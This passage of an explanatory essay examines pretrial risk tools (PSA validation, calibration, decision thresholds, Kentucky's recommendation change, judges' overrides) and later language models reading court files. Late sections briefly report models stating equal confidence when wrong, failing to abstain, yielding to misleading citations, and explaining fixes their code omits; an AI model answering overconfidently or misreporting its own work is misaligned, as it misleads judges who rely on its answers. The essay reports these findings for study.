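*Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes each step in turning facts about a defendant into a recommendation in the Oregon county that includes Portland. For example, a thirty-year-old with a pending charge (1 point), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (1 point) and one missed court date in the past two years (2 points) scores four points. That score puts the defendant in the fourth of six risk groups for missing court, and 35.3 per cent of the people in that group did miss it. A separate score, which also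 counts age and past sentences to jail or prison, determines the defendant's risk group for new arrests. Staff look up both groups on a grid of recommendations, which range from release without conditions to a weekly phone call and perhaps a monthly visit.

The points and groups are based on statistics about past defendants, but the grid is local policy. Research can estimate whether weekly calls bring more people back to court than monthly ones, but it can't determine how much supervision a county should impose on people who haven't been convicted. APPR's *Promoting Success* explains that the PSA makes no recommendation to release or detain, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that the local grid should never include detention or money bail. Multnomah's judges use the tool only to choose a level of monitoring.

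*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) points out that the same score can lead to different conditions elsewhere. San Francisco, for example, added rules that raise supervision for certain charges above the level the score alone would produce. A judge who wants to know where a suggestion came from needs to see the grid and know who wrote it.

### How well a score ranks people

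The share of correct predictions is a nearly useless measure when misconduct is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures discrimination in the statistical sense, meaning how well a tool separates people who will miss court from people who won't. Suppose a judge releases five defendants. Two of them, with scores of 5 and 2, miss court, and the other three, with scores of 1, 3 and 4, appear. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who appeared makes six pairs. The defendant with a 5 outscores all three who appeared, and the defendant with a 2 outscores one. The person who missed court therefore has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A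 tie counts as half a pair. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at the top of that range, when a tool compares a person who has the predicted outcome with one who doesn't, it ranks them wrongly about a quarter of the time. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

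Newer results for the PSA are similar. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson examined 7,077 closed cases and found an AUC of 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests. Severson and colleagues found 0.713 and 0.678 in 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. The AUC for felony defendants in Multnomah County was lower, below 0.6 on both outcomes, which Lovins and Magnuson rate as weak. They suggest that long felony cases give people more chances to miss a hearing, but they could not confirm this with their data.

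The verbal ratings in such studies are less useful than the numbers. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.633 "acceptable", while Severson and colleagues use a scale on which 0.63 is poor.

Performance across racial groups also needs a local check. Desmarais and colleagues found mostly comparable results, but in three comparisons the tools predicted notably worse for defendants of colour. In Multnomah, the AUC for missed court dates was 0.607 for Black defendants and 0.630 for white defendants. Severson and colleagues could not test this properly because race was missing from nearly two-thirds of their records.

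The PSA's separate warning flag for violence performs much worse than its other scores. Its AUC was 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah, where officials had already decided to leave it out of the reports judges receive. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* found that the flag performed poorly for Black defendants in that New Mexico county.

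### Whether the percentages are right

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tool might give three groups of defendants risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent when the true rates are 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Its AUC would be the same with the correct figures, but a judge who believes the percentages will think the defendants are twice as risky as they are.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent will miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

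The PSA gives the judge a score from 1 to 6 and no percentage, so its meaning has to come from local records. These are the shares of defendants who missed court at each score:

| PSA score for missing court | Multnomah County | Two New Mexico districts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 51.5% |

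A score of 2 meant about a one-in-four chance of missing a hearing in Multnomah and a one-in-six chance in New Mexico. The comparison is rough, because the mix of charges differed and the two places may have recorded missed hearings slightly differently.

Appearance rates can also differ widely within one state while the AUC stays nearly the same. New Mexico's First and Thirteenth Districts had AUCs of 0.704 and 0.700 for missed court dates, yet 65.0 per cent of defendants appeared in the First and 78.9 per cent in the Thirteenth. Defendants in the First District scored about half a point higher on average, but that would explain perhaps 4 of the 14 percentage points.

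A judge should therefore ask for recent outcome rates from the same court, preferably for the same type of charge. APPR recommends validating the PSA locally before using it, or after a year if that is impossible, and again every few years. The California Legislature's *CA SB36* requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies.

### Where the cut-off comes from

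Even a perfectly calibrated percentage leaves the decision open. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit misconduct if released. Count a needless detention, meaning the jailing of someone who would have come back and stayed out of trouble, as a loss of 1. Count a missed case of misconduct, where the judge releases someone who then commits it, as a loss of k. The expected losses are:

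Release: p × k

Detention: (1 − p) × 1

Detention is the better choice when 1 − p is smaller than pk, which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the cut-off is 50 per cent. If a missed case of misconduct is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25 per cent.

If a hundred defendants each have a 30 per cent risk of misconduct, releasing them all leads to 30 cases of misconduct, and detaining them all jails 70 people needlessly. If one case of misconduct counts as much as one needless detention (k = 1), the losses are 30 and 70, so release is better. If it counts three times as much (k = 3), the losses are 90 and 70, so detention is better. Two judges can therefore accept the same prediction and still disagree about the recommendation, and more data on the risk won't settle their disagreement.

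The cut-off also depends on calibration. With k = 3, a judge following the rates in the table would detain a defendant with a score of 2 in Multnomah but release one with the same score in New Mexico. The judge would also jail everybody in Multnomah who scored above the lowest score, which suggests that 3 is too high for an ordinary missed hearing.

Running the formula backwards shows how large k must be to justify a recommendation. In national figures from the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), only 8 per cent of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, though that was about four times the 2 per cent rate among people without it. Detaining everyone with the flag on that basis alone makes sense only if a violent arrest is at least 11.5 times as bad as a needless detention. That may be a reasonable ratio for attempted murder, but Multnomah's list of violent offences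 includes hazing as well as aggravated murder, so one value of k has to cover very different harms.

The formula makes two simplifications that favour detention. It counts jail as harmless for anyone who would have committed misconduct, though that person may also lose a job or a home. If detention counts as a loss of 1 for everyone detained, the cut-off becomes 1/k, and with k = 3 a defendant with a 30 per cent risk should be released. The formula also ignores options between jail and unconditional release. If text reminders cut the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, releasing a hundred people with reminders gives a loss of 60 at k = 3, compared with 70 for detaining them.

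A judge's own k may include a concern that no bail law mentions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, observes that mistakes are visible only when the judge is lenient. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back. An elected judge therefore has a personal reason to treat misconduct as worse than the law does.

### Kentucky changes the recommendation but not the score

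*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in Kentucky law to study the effect of a recommendation apart from the prediction behind it. The state's risk tool gave defendants up to 24 points, but court officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) had 13 points and counted as moderate risk. Having no verified means of support added one point, which would make the same defendant high risk.

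From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the formula. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough.

The cut-off at 14 was a policy choice. About 90 per cent of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature wanted more leniency and got it by recommending release for many more people, without changing anyone's score.

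Albright compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk cases as the control group. For low and moderate risk, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of about half. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law changed, which suggests that recommendations matter for more than the information they carry. Judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly one in two of these cases.

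A second comparison used only cases close to the cut-off. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the cut-off and "high" for those above it. The 6.2-point difference between the two gaps is the estimated effect of the recommendation, on a base of 16 per cent.

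The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, so some of the effect could come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the change. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the remaining effect is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The effect also appeared among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points, for whom the label "low risk" gave a judge very little information. Their rate had been 66 per cent and rose by 14 to 15 points.

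This is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, although there were less than three months of data from before the law. The reason is less certain. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong. That would lower the judge's k, and a fall from 4 to 2 would raise the cut-off from 20 to 33 per cent. But judges who simply respected the legislature's wishes would probably have produced the same pattern.

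Fewer people left jail than the bail figures suggest. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, but full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Presumably, many of the people the law spared from money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

The benefit also differed by race. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had been released without money bail at similar rates.

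Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, so a uniform recommendation widened the racial gap. If every judge had followed it, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely to be released without money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

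### Aims that the score leaves out

Suppose a court is sentencing a 68-year-old accountant who stole a client's life savings and a 19-year-old who stole a bicycle for the third time. A risk tool will probably give the teenager the higher score, since youth and earlier convictions add points. Few people would conclude that the teenager deserves the longer sentence.

The omitted payoff problem arises when a decision serves aims that are not part of the outcome the tool predicts. Sentencing usually has several such aims. One is desert, meaning that the punishment should fit the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame for it. Another is deterrence, or discouraging other people from committing the same crime. Even an accurate forecast of rearrest measures neither, which is one reason to bar its use in setting the length of a sentence, as Indiana's Supreme Court did in *Malenchik*.

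Bail is different because many laws let the judge consider only risk. Albright describes the legal aim as setting the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's appearance and public safety. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because the alleged crime was disgraceful adds an aim that such a law excludes. The omitted payoff problem therefore supports many overrides at sentencing but few at bail hearings.

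Even in bail, though, the predicted outcome can leave out differences that matter. Lovins and Magnuson recorded one missed hearing and five missed hearings as the same result, as validation studies commonly do.

Forecasts from language models need the same check. Suppose a model gives a claimant a 70 per cent chance of winning. Unless someone has compared many such forecasts with results, the judge cannot know whether claimants given that figure win seven times in ten. The forecast may also concern how courts usually rule, whereas the judge has to decide what the law requires. If local courts have been misreading a statute, an accurate prediction of their rulings will repeat the mistake.

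### When a mismatch is reason enough

A mismatch is enough to justify an override when the recommendation rests on a reason the law does not allow for that outcome. For example, if a statute permits detention only to protect other people, but a local scheme recommends it for anyone with the top score for missing court, the judge should refuse to detain on that ground, even if the prediction is very accurate. The judge should also reject a recommendation to lengthen a sentence because of risk where the law ties sentence length to the seriousness of the crime.

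If the mismatch is smaller, as when the score predicts any arrest but the legal test is danger, or if nobody has validated the tool locally, the judge should give the recommendation less weight and decide the legal question on the other evidence. The decision may well match the recommendation anyway. A modest AUC is no reason to do the opposite of what the tool suggests, especially as the judge's own estimate may be worse.

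Disagreement about k is harder, and depends largely on who chose the cut-off. In Kentucky, an elected legislature chose it. A judge there who demanded money bail from most moderate-risk defendants because they thought the law was generally too soft would be replacing the state's policy with their own. A grid written by a local committee has less authority, but a judge who rejects it in every case should ask the committee to change it.

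The judge has a better argument when the stakes in one case differ from those the cut-off assumes and the law lets the judge consider them. If a defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent, a needless detention might do twice the usual harm. That would halve k from 3 to 1.5 and raise the cut-off from 25 to 40 per cent, so a defendant with a 30 per cent risk should be released.

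## Recognising cases with missing, wrong or rare facts

A tool that predicts the relevant outcome well on average can still be wrong about the person in court because of a single fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going close to zero.

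Meehl still favoured the table, and most of the evidence supported him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess's scores did at least as well as either of two prison psychiatrists. Recht also cites a review of 136 later comparisons, in which formulas clearly beat experts in 46 per cent of cases, roughly tied in 48 per cent and did clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent.

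Recht thinks the formula beats the expert almost by definition. If people are grouped by their recorded facts and the future resembles the past, the prediction that was right most often for a group will also score best on average for its future members. A statistical rule supplies that prediction, so an expert with the same facts can at best match it. But the argument assumes that both have the same facts, and someone who has seen the plaster cast knows a fact that is missing from the records.

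### What makes a fact a broken leg

Glotz's broken leg is a good reason to override the table because anyone can verify it, it has a large and obvious effect on whether he goes to the cinema, and the table doesn't already account for it. The 90 per cent figure already includes Fridays when Glotz was tired or it rained, so a light drizzle is no reason to depart from it.

Few facts at a bail hearing clearly justify overriding the score, though a one-way ticket for the day before trial comes close. A defendant's drug problem usually doesn't, because a long criminal record may already reflect it, and a judge who adds it to the score may be counting it twice. A good excuse for a missed hearing makes the defendant a better risk than the score suggests, because the formula's weight for a missed date is an average over people with and without excuses. But the excuse doesn't cancel the rest of the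 record.

Meehl accepted that an expert might notice something the table lacked, but he wanted to check such guesses against results over many cases. With Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he warned in *Science* in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

A judge who spots most of the real exceptions can still make more errors than the tool by seeing exceptions where there are none. Suppose a tool predicts that 1,000 defendants will return to court. Twenty of them have a "broken leg", a fact that makes their absence almost certain, and 90 per cent of the other 980 will return. A judge spots 18 of the 20 but also wrongly sees a broken leg in a tenth of the others, which is 98 people. Overriding the tool in all these cases corrects the 18 predictions, but it also makes about 88 correct predictions wrong and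 fixes only about 10 others by luck. The judge ends up with about 60 more errors than the tool. To break even, the judge would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about 2.3 per cent of the 980 ordinary cases.

### Decisions that no simple rule explains

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for unusual decisions in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates there choose between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a secured bond, which does. The study compared each magistrate's decisions with simple rules fitted to those same decisions, using data on 21 magistrates and 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025. It did not examine overrides of a tool.

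The rules were decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and whether another case is pending, that ends in a predicted decision. Several trees may fit one magistrate's decisions about equally well, so a single tree's mistakes could depend on which tree the researchers picked. They therefore used a program that lists every small tree that fits nearly as well as the best one. The lists ranged from seven trees for one magistrate to more than a thousand for others. The researchers called a decision "unexplainable" only if every tree on the magistrate's list predicted it wrongly.

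About 18 per cent of decisions met that test, ranging from 2 to 33 per cent across magistrates. Much of this variation comes from how closely each magistrate's decisions follow a simple rule. A decision can count as unexplainable only if the best tree also gets it wrong, and the best trees matched 99 per cent of one magistrate's decisions but only about 60 per cent of another's. A magistrate who refuses almost everybody is easy to match, even if he listens carefully. Across the county, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases, so always predicting refusal would have been wrong in 17.5 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that the trees could not explain. The 18 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many defendants were unusual.

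The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of 100 unexplainable decisions and traced all of them to three causes:

- Some forms contained errors. In one case the data showed a personal bond although the magistrate's notes argued against it, and somebody had ticked more than one box.
- Some information came from outside the county. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond.
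- Some details had no place in the data. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first received a personal bond.

If an entry used to calculate a risk score is false, or a record from another county is missing, the best remedy is to correct the input and recalculate the score, which keeps whatever the tool gets right. Only a rare fact requires the judge to estimate its effect without the tool.

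Manchanda and colleagues did not measure whether the magistrates' decisions were right. The man who had been in custody elsewhere may have missed his next hearing too. The hearing records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any record will contain something that the data leaves out. Comparing them with the records of decisions the trees did explain would show whether such details are more common in decisions the trees could not explain.

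Some of the unexplained decisions may reflect the magistrate more than the defendant. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed the decisions that no decision tree could explain, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

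### Child-welfare staff and erroneous scores

There is better evidence that people can catch a machine's bad inputs, but it comes from child welfare. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score of 1 to 20, calculated from official records about the family. A software fault made some database queries incorrectly return zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

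When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which it was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. The riskiest cases carried a label that meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the label, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

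The tool did influence the staff. Among cases that deserved the label, the investigation rate rose from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent afterwards. Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only at the top of the scale. The same pattern would be worrying in a bail court, where a score that is too high can put somebody in jail. But judges may lean the other way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

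The corrected score is a better calculation, but it may still be wrong about a family. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low and for 15 per cent of the others. This is some evidence that the hotline staff had recognised real need, though limited, because the social workers' decisions were also judgments by the same child-welfare system.

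De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and look at the original records, where the family's history was correct. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which may also have helped. Both explanations are plausible, though the researchers could not test them. A judge who receives only a score sheet has nothing to check the score against, and a judge who has had a score in every case since appointment may never have learned to read the record without one.

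### Too few cases and uncertain outcomes

Sometimes the record is complete and correct, but the court has dealt with very few people like the defendant. Suppose it has released eight defendants over 75 who had missed a hearing before, and six of them came back. The return rate is 75 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate for such people could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range:

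(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 6 of 8, the interval runs from about 41 to 93 per cent. For 600 of 800, also 75 per cent, it runs from about 72 to 78 per cent. If a court releases people who have at least a 60 per cent chance of returning, the larger sample supports release, but the smaller one can't establish whether the chance is above or below 60 per cent.

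A points formula hides this problem. Its weights come mostly from younger defendants rather than from the eight similar people, but the score looks as reliable as any other. Adding more detail to the formula may not help. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that the more precisely a system describes a person, the fewer past cases match. Age, charge and history together might reduce 800 comparable defendants to eight.

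More data would narrow the interval but would not make the individual's behaviour certain. With 80,000 cases, the court would know the rate almost exactly, but one person in four would still fail to return. Some of what happens between the hearing and the trial, such as a new job or a quarrel at home, is not in any record on the day of the decision. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information can reduce it and aleatoric if it can't.

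The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that a particular young offender is certain either to reoffend or not, whatever the reoffending rate in his group. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill defended the use of statistics on individual patients. He observed that doctors also choose treatments from what they have seen before, "whether it be in only two or three cases or in a score". His point also applies to judges, since a judge who distrusts a forecast based on eight elderly defendants may be relying on the memory of only two such defendants.

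A small sample is therefore a reason to give the score less weight and to look harder for evidence about the defendant, such as a daughter who will drive them to court, but it does not show that the opposite recommendation would be better. When a large sample gives a 75 per cent chance of return, uncertainty about the individual defendant is no reason to depart from the forecast. That uncertainty matters only when deciding how much risk justifies detention.

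### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right for people whom a data-driven rule does not fit. Even if the rule is very accurate on average, a decision-maker could not assume that it fits a particular person without first taking reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception. The care required would grow with the possible harm.

Three factors determine whether a decision respects the right. Individualisation is how far the rule takes account of the person's relevant circumstances. Uncertainty includes any that remains however much information is collected, as well as any that more information could reduce. Harm is what the decision would do to the person if the rule were wrong. Individualisation alone is not enough. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides at birth whether to confine a baby for life because it predicts the child will commit murder.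 Even if the rule used every fact available that day, confinement would be indefensible because so much about the child's future is unknowable.

A person may be an exception because the data include few people like them or because the formula is too simple. For example, an additive score may be unable to represent a fact that matters only in combination with another. The data may also lack the decisive fact or come from a different place or period. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a study of models that follow court cases from start to finish, cites evidence from Florida and Kentucky that models of reoffending transfer poorly between jurisdictions.

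Under the proposal, a detained defendant could ask whether the judge had enough reason to apply the prediction to him. This differs from a right to correct errors because he would not have to show that the prediction was mistaken, which is impossible when he cannot prove that he would have returned to court. The US Supreme Court set a similar requirement for sentencing in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), when it rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

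Cen and Raghavan want doubt to favour the less harmful decision. This is straightforward when the harm falls mainly on the person the decision concerns, but it is harder in bail cases. Releasing a defendant accused of domestic violence may put someone else in danger, so a judge who doubts the prediction still has to compare the harm of wrongly releasing the defendant with the harm of wrongly detaining them.

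The right is most useful when the score seems not to fit the defendant but nobody can identify a specific fact it missed. It would not entitle the defendant to release, but the judge could not detain him on the score alone and would need either further evidence of risk or a less harmful order.

### Systems that flag their own doubtful cases

A tool can help by marking the cases in which its recommendation is weak. The simplest method is abstention, where the system gives no answer if its confidence falls below a set level or it lacks the necessary information. Somewhat similarly, Allegheny County's tool showed a score only when it had enough information, so staff saw no score for 7.5 per cent of calls.

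Learning to defer is more ambitious than abstaining because the system estimates the human's chance of being right as well as its own. It passes a case to the human when the human is likely to do better. Suppose a tool is 70 per cent likely to be right in two groups of cases, while judges are right 80 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. An abstaining tool treats both groups alike because its own accuracy is the same in both, but a tool that has learned to defer leaves the first group to the judge and gives a recommendation in the second. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a related method in medical diagnosis, where dividing cases between software and people gave more accurate results than either achieved alone.

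A system that defers some cases to judges would be hard to train for bail decisions. It needs to learn when judges are right, but nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Deferring would still have a clear benefit, because the judge would see no number to anchor on.

Both methods fail when the system reports high confidence in a prediction it has no basis for making. This can happen because the system's confidence, like its prediction, is based on the recorded facts. The table gives Glotz the same 90 per cent on the Friday when he has a broken leg as on any other, because it doesn't record injuries.

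A tool can misjudge an unusual defendant even when it records the unusual fact. Logistic regression, the technique behind many risk tools, multiplies the odds of misconduct by a fixed amount for each one-unit increase in a factor. If a defendant with no earlier arrests has a 20 per cent risk and each arrest multiplies the odds by 1.2, ten arrests give a risk of about 61 per cent. Forty give 99.7 per cent, even if nobody in the data had more than ten, so the forecast can be nearly certain without any comparable cases to support it. A tool with a maximum score, such as the PSA, avoids the extreme percentage but puts the unusual defendant in the same group as many ordinary ones. Courts could reduce the problem by asking suppliers to print the number of comparable past cases beside each score.

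### What changes when the system reads the file

A language model can use facts that a risk tool has no field for. If the file contains a jail record that explains a missed hearing, the model may find it. Recht notes that far more information meets Meehl's condition of machine-readable data today than in 1954, because language models can process written records.

Written text seems to matter more than the model's general knowledge. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure the language of exchanges among residents of low-security correctional facilities. Those measures strongly predicted reoffending in a setting where the few recorded facts predicted little. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), by contrast, a model received only the recorded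 facts about defendants, and its predictions added nothing to what those facts already explained. A likely reason, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is that complex methods gain most from rich data such as text, while the usual inputs of a risk tool are few and simple.

A model given the whole file may still miss the decisive page. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. With the full folder, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points across the six models. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38 to 71 per cent. The models stated similar confidence whether they were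 right or wrong.

Court files may be easier or harder than financial ones, and an audit of the grading found that some of Sánchez's conclusions depended on how strict it was. Still, the task is close to a judge's, since a model might have to connect a date in the court record with a booking sheet from another county to establish that a missed hearing was excusable.

Some facts are not in the file. In Harris County, many decisive details came out at the hearing, so a model given the file that morning would not have had them. The magistrate wrote these details down while giving reasons for the decision.

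For a risk tool, a rare case is an unusual person, such as a first-time defendant aged eighty, while for a language model it may be a recent or obscure piece of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models without access to documents or search tools. Seven of the ten hardest open questions required only an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 conciliation law applied. Supplying the sources should help with such questions, but *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that legal models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the researchers altered the context. Medical models, by contrast, reliably benefited from verified sources.

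The evidence on whether language models recognise their own limits is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing or an assumption is false. A model faces such a question when a file records a curfew violation but not the reason for it. *AbstentionBench* found that even the best models of the time struggled to decline these questions, and that extra training in reasoning made models more accurate on ordinary questions but worse at declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had registered a problem as unsolvable, although this did not show in their answers.

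Later results are more encouraging. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a change in training made models better at declining to answer when a task is underspecified. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better calibrated confidence than smaller ones of the same generation, and that strong models were too cautious about unknowable questions. But one of the newest models in that test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst calibration. A court therefore needs test results for the particular model it uses, preferably on files with a decisive fact deliberately removed.

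Language models can also introduce errors when courts or their suppliers use them to build risk tools. Past decisions affect the outcomes in the data. If a court phones its riskier defendants every week and most of them return, a model that doesn't account for the calls will wrongly predict that such people are safe to release without them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, where the same problem arises. Without guidance, the five newest models handled it correctly in 23 per cent of child-welfare answers and 2 per cent of healthcare answers. With full instructions about what to predict and how, the models were right at least 99 per cent of the time. In 57 per cent of the newest models' unguided child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the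 code did not fix it.

A judge can still use a language model to look for a "broken leg", a rare fact that the recommendation doesn't account for, if the question is narrow and the answer is easy to check. Asking "Does anything in the file explain the missed hearing on 3 March, and on which page?" is better than asking whether the case is unusual. Sánchez recommends requiring a source for every claim, and with a page number the judge can confirm a positive answer in a minute. A negative answer is much harder to confirm, so the judge should also ask the defendant.

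## Recognising cases that turn on competing values

A judge can have every relevant fact and still not know what to decide. For example, a defendant on curfew might drive a neighbour to the emergency room at midnight. Once the hospital record is in the file, nobody disputes what happened. An AI system that applies the curfew order as written will get the facts right and recommend finding a violation. The judge still has to decide whether breaking curfew for that reason should count against the defendant.

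### Equity, open texture and right answers

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and no general wording fits every case. When a rule goes wrong for this reason, equity corrects it, and the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if present. Aristotle compared this with the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. On his account, the judge can refuse a recommendation to punish the driver if whoever set the curfew would have made an exception for a medical emergency, but not just because the judge thinks curfews are pointless.

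H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), thought that rules have a clear core and an uncertain edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but its wording does not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture and thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts or choose in advance between aims that have not yet come into conflict, such as quiet in the park and children's enjoyment of it. When such a case arises, the judge has to make that choice. If an AI system recommends a fine for the toy car, the judge can therefore decide differently without first proving the recommendation wrong, because the rule does not settle the answer.

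Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have this freedom. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin such principles are part of the law, and a hard case nearly always has a right answer, the one that fits and best justifies the law as a whole. He imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could find it. A machine might come closer to Hercules than any person does, so a judge who rejects its recommendation should give an argument for doing so. Accepting it also requires an argument, because on Dworkin's view a result is right only if the argument for it is right.

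### A war-crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have tested language models on cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. For the first test, described in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had put to 31 American federal judges. Posner and Saran released the first results in January 2025.

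The appeal is based on the real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, for helping Bosnian Serb forces that committed atrocities. The outcome depends on whether the law requires the prosecution to prove that the accused "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes, or only that he knowingly helped the people who committed them.

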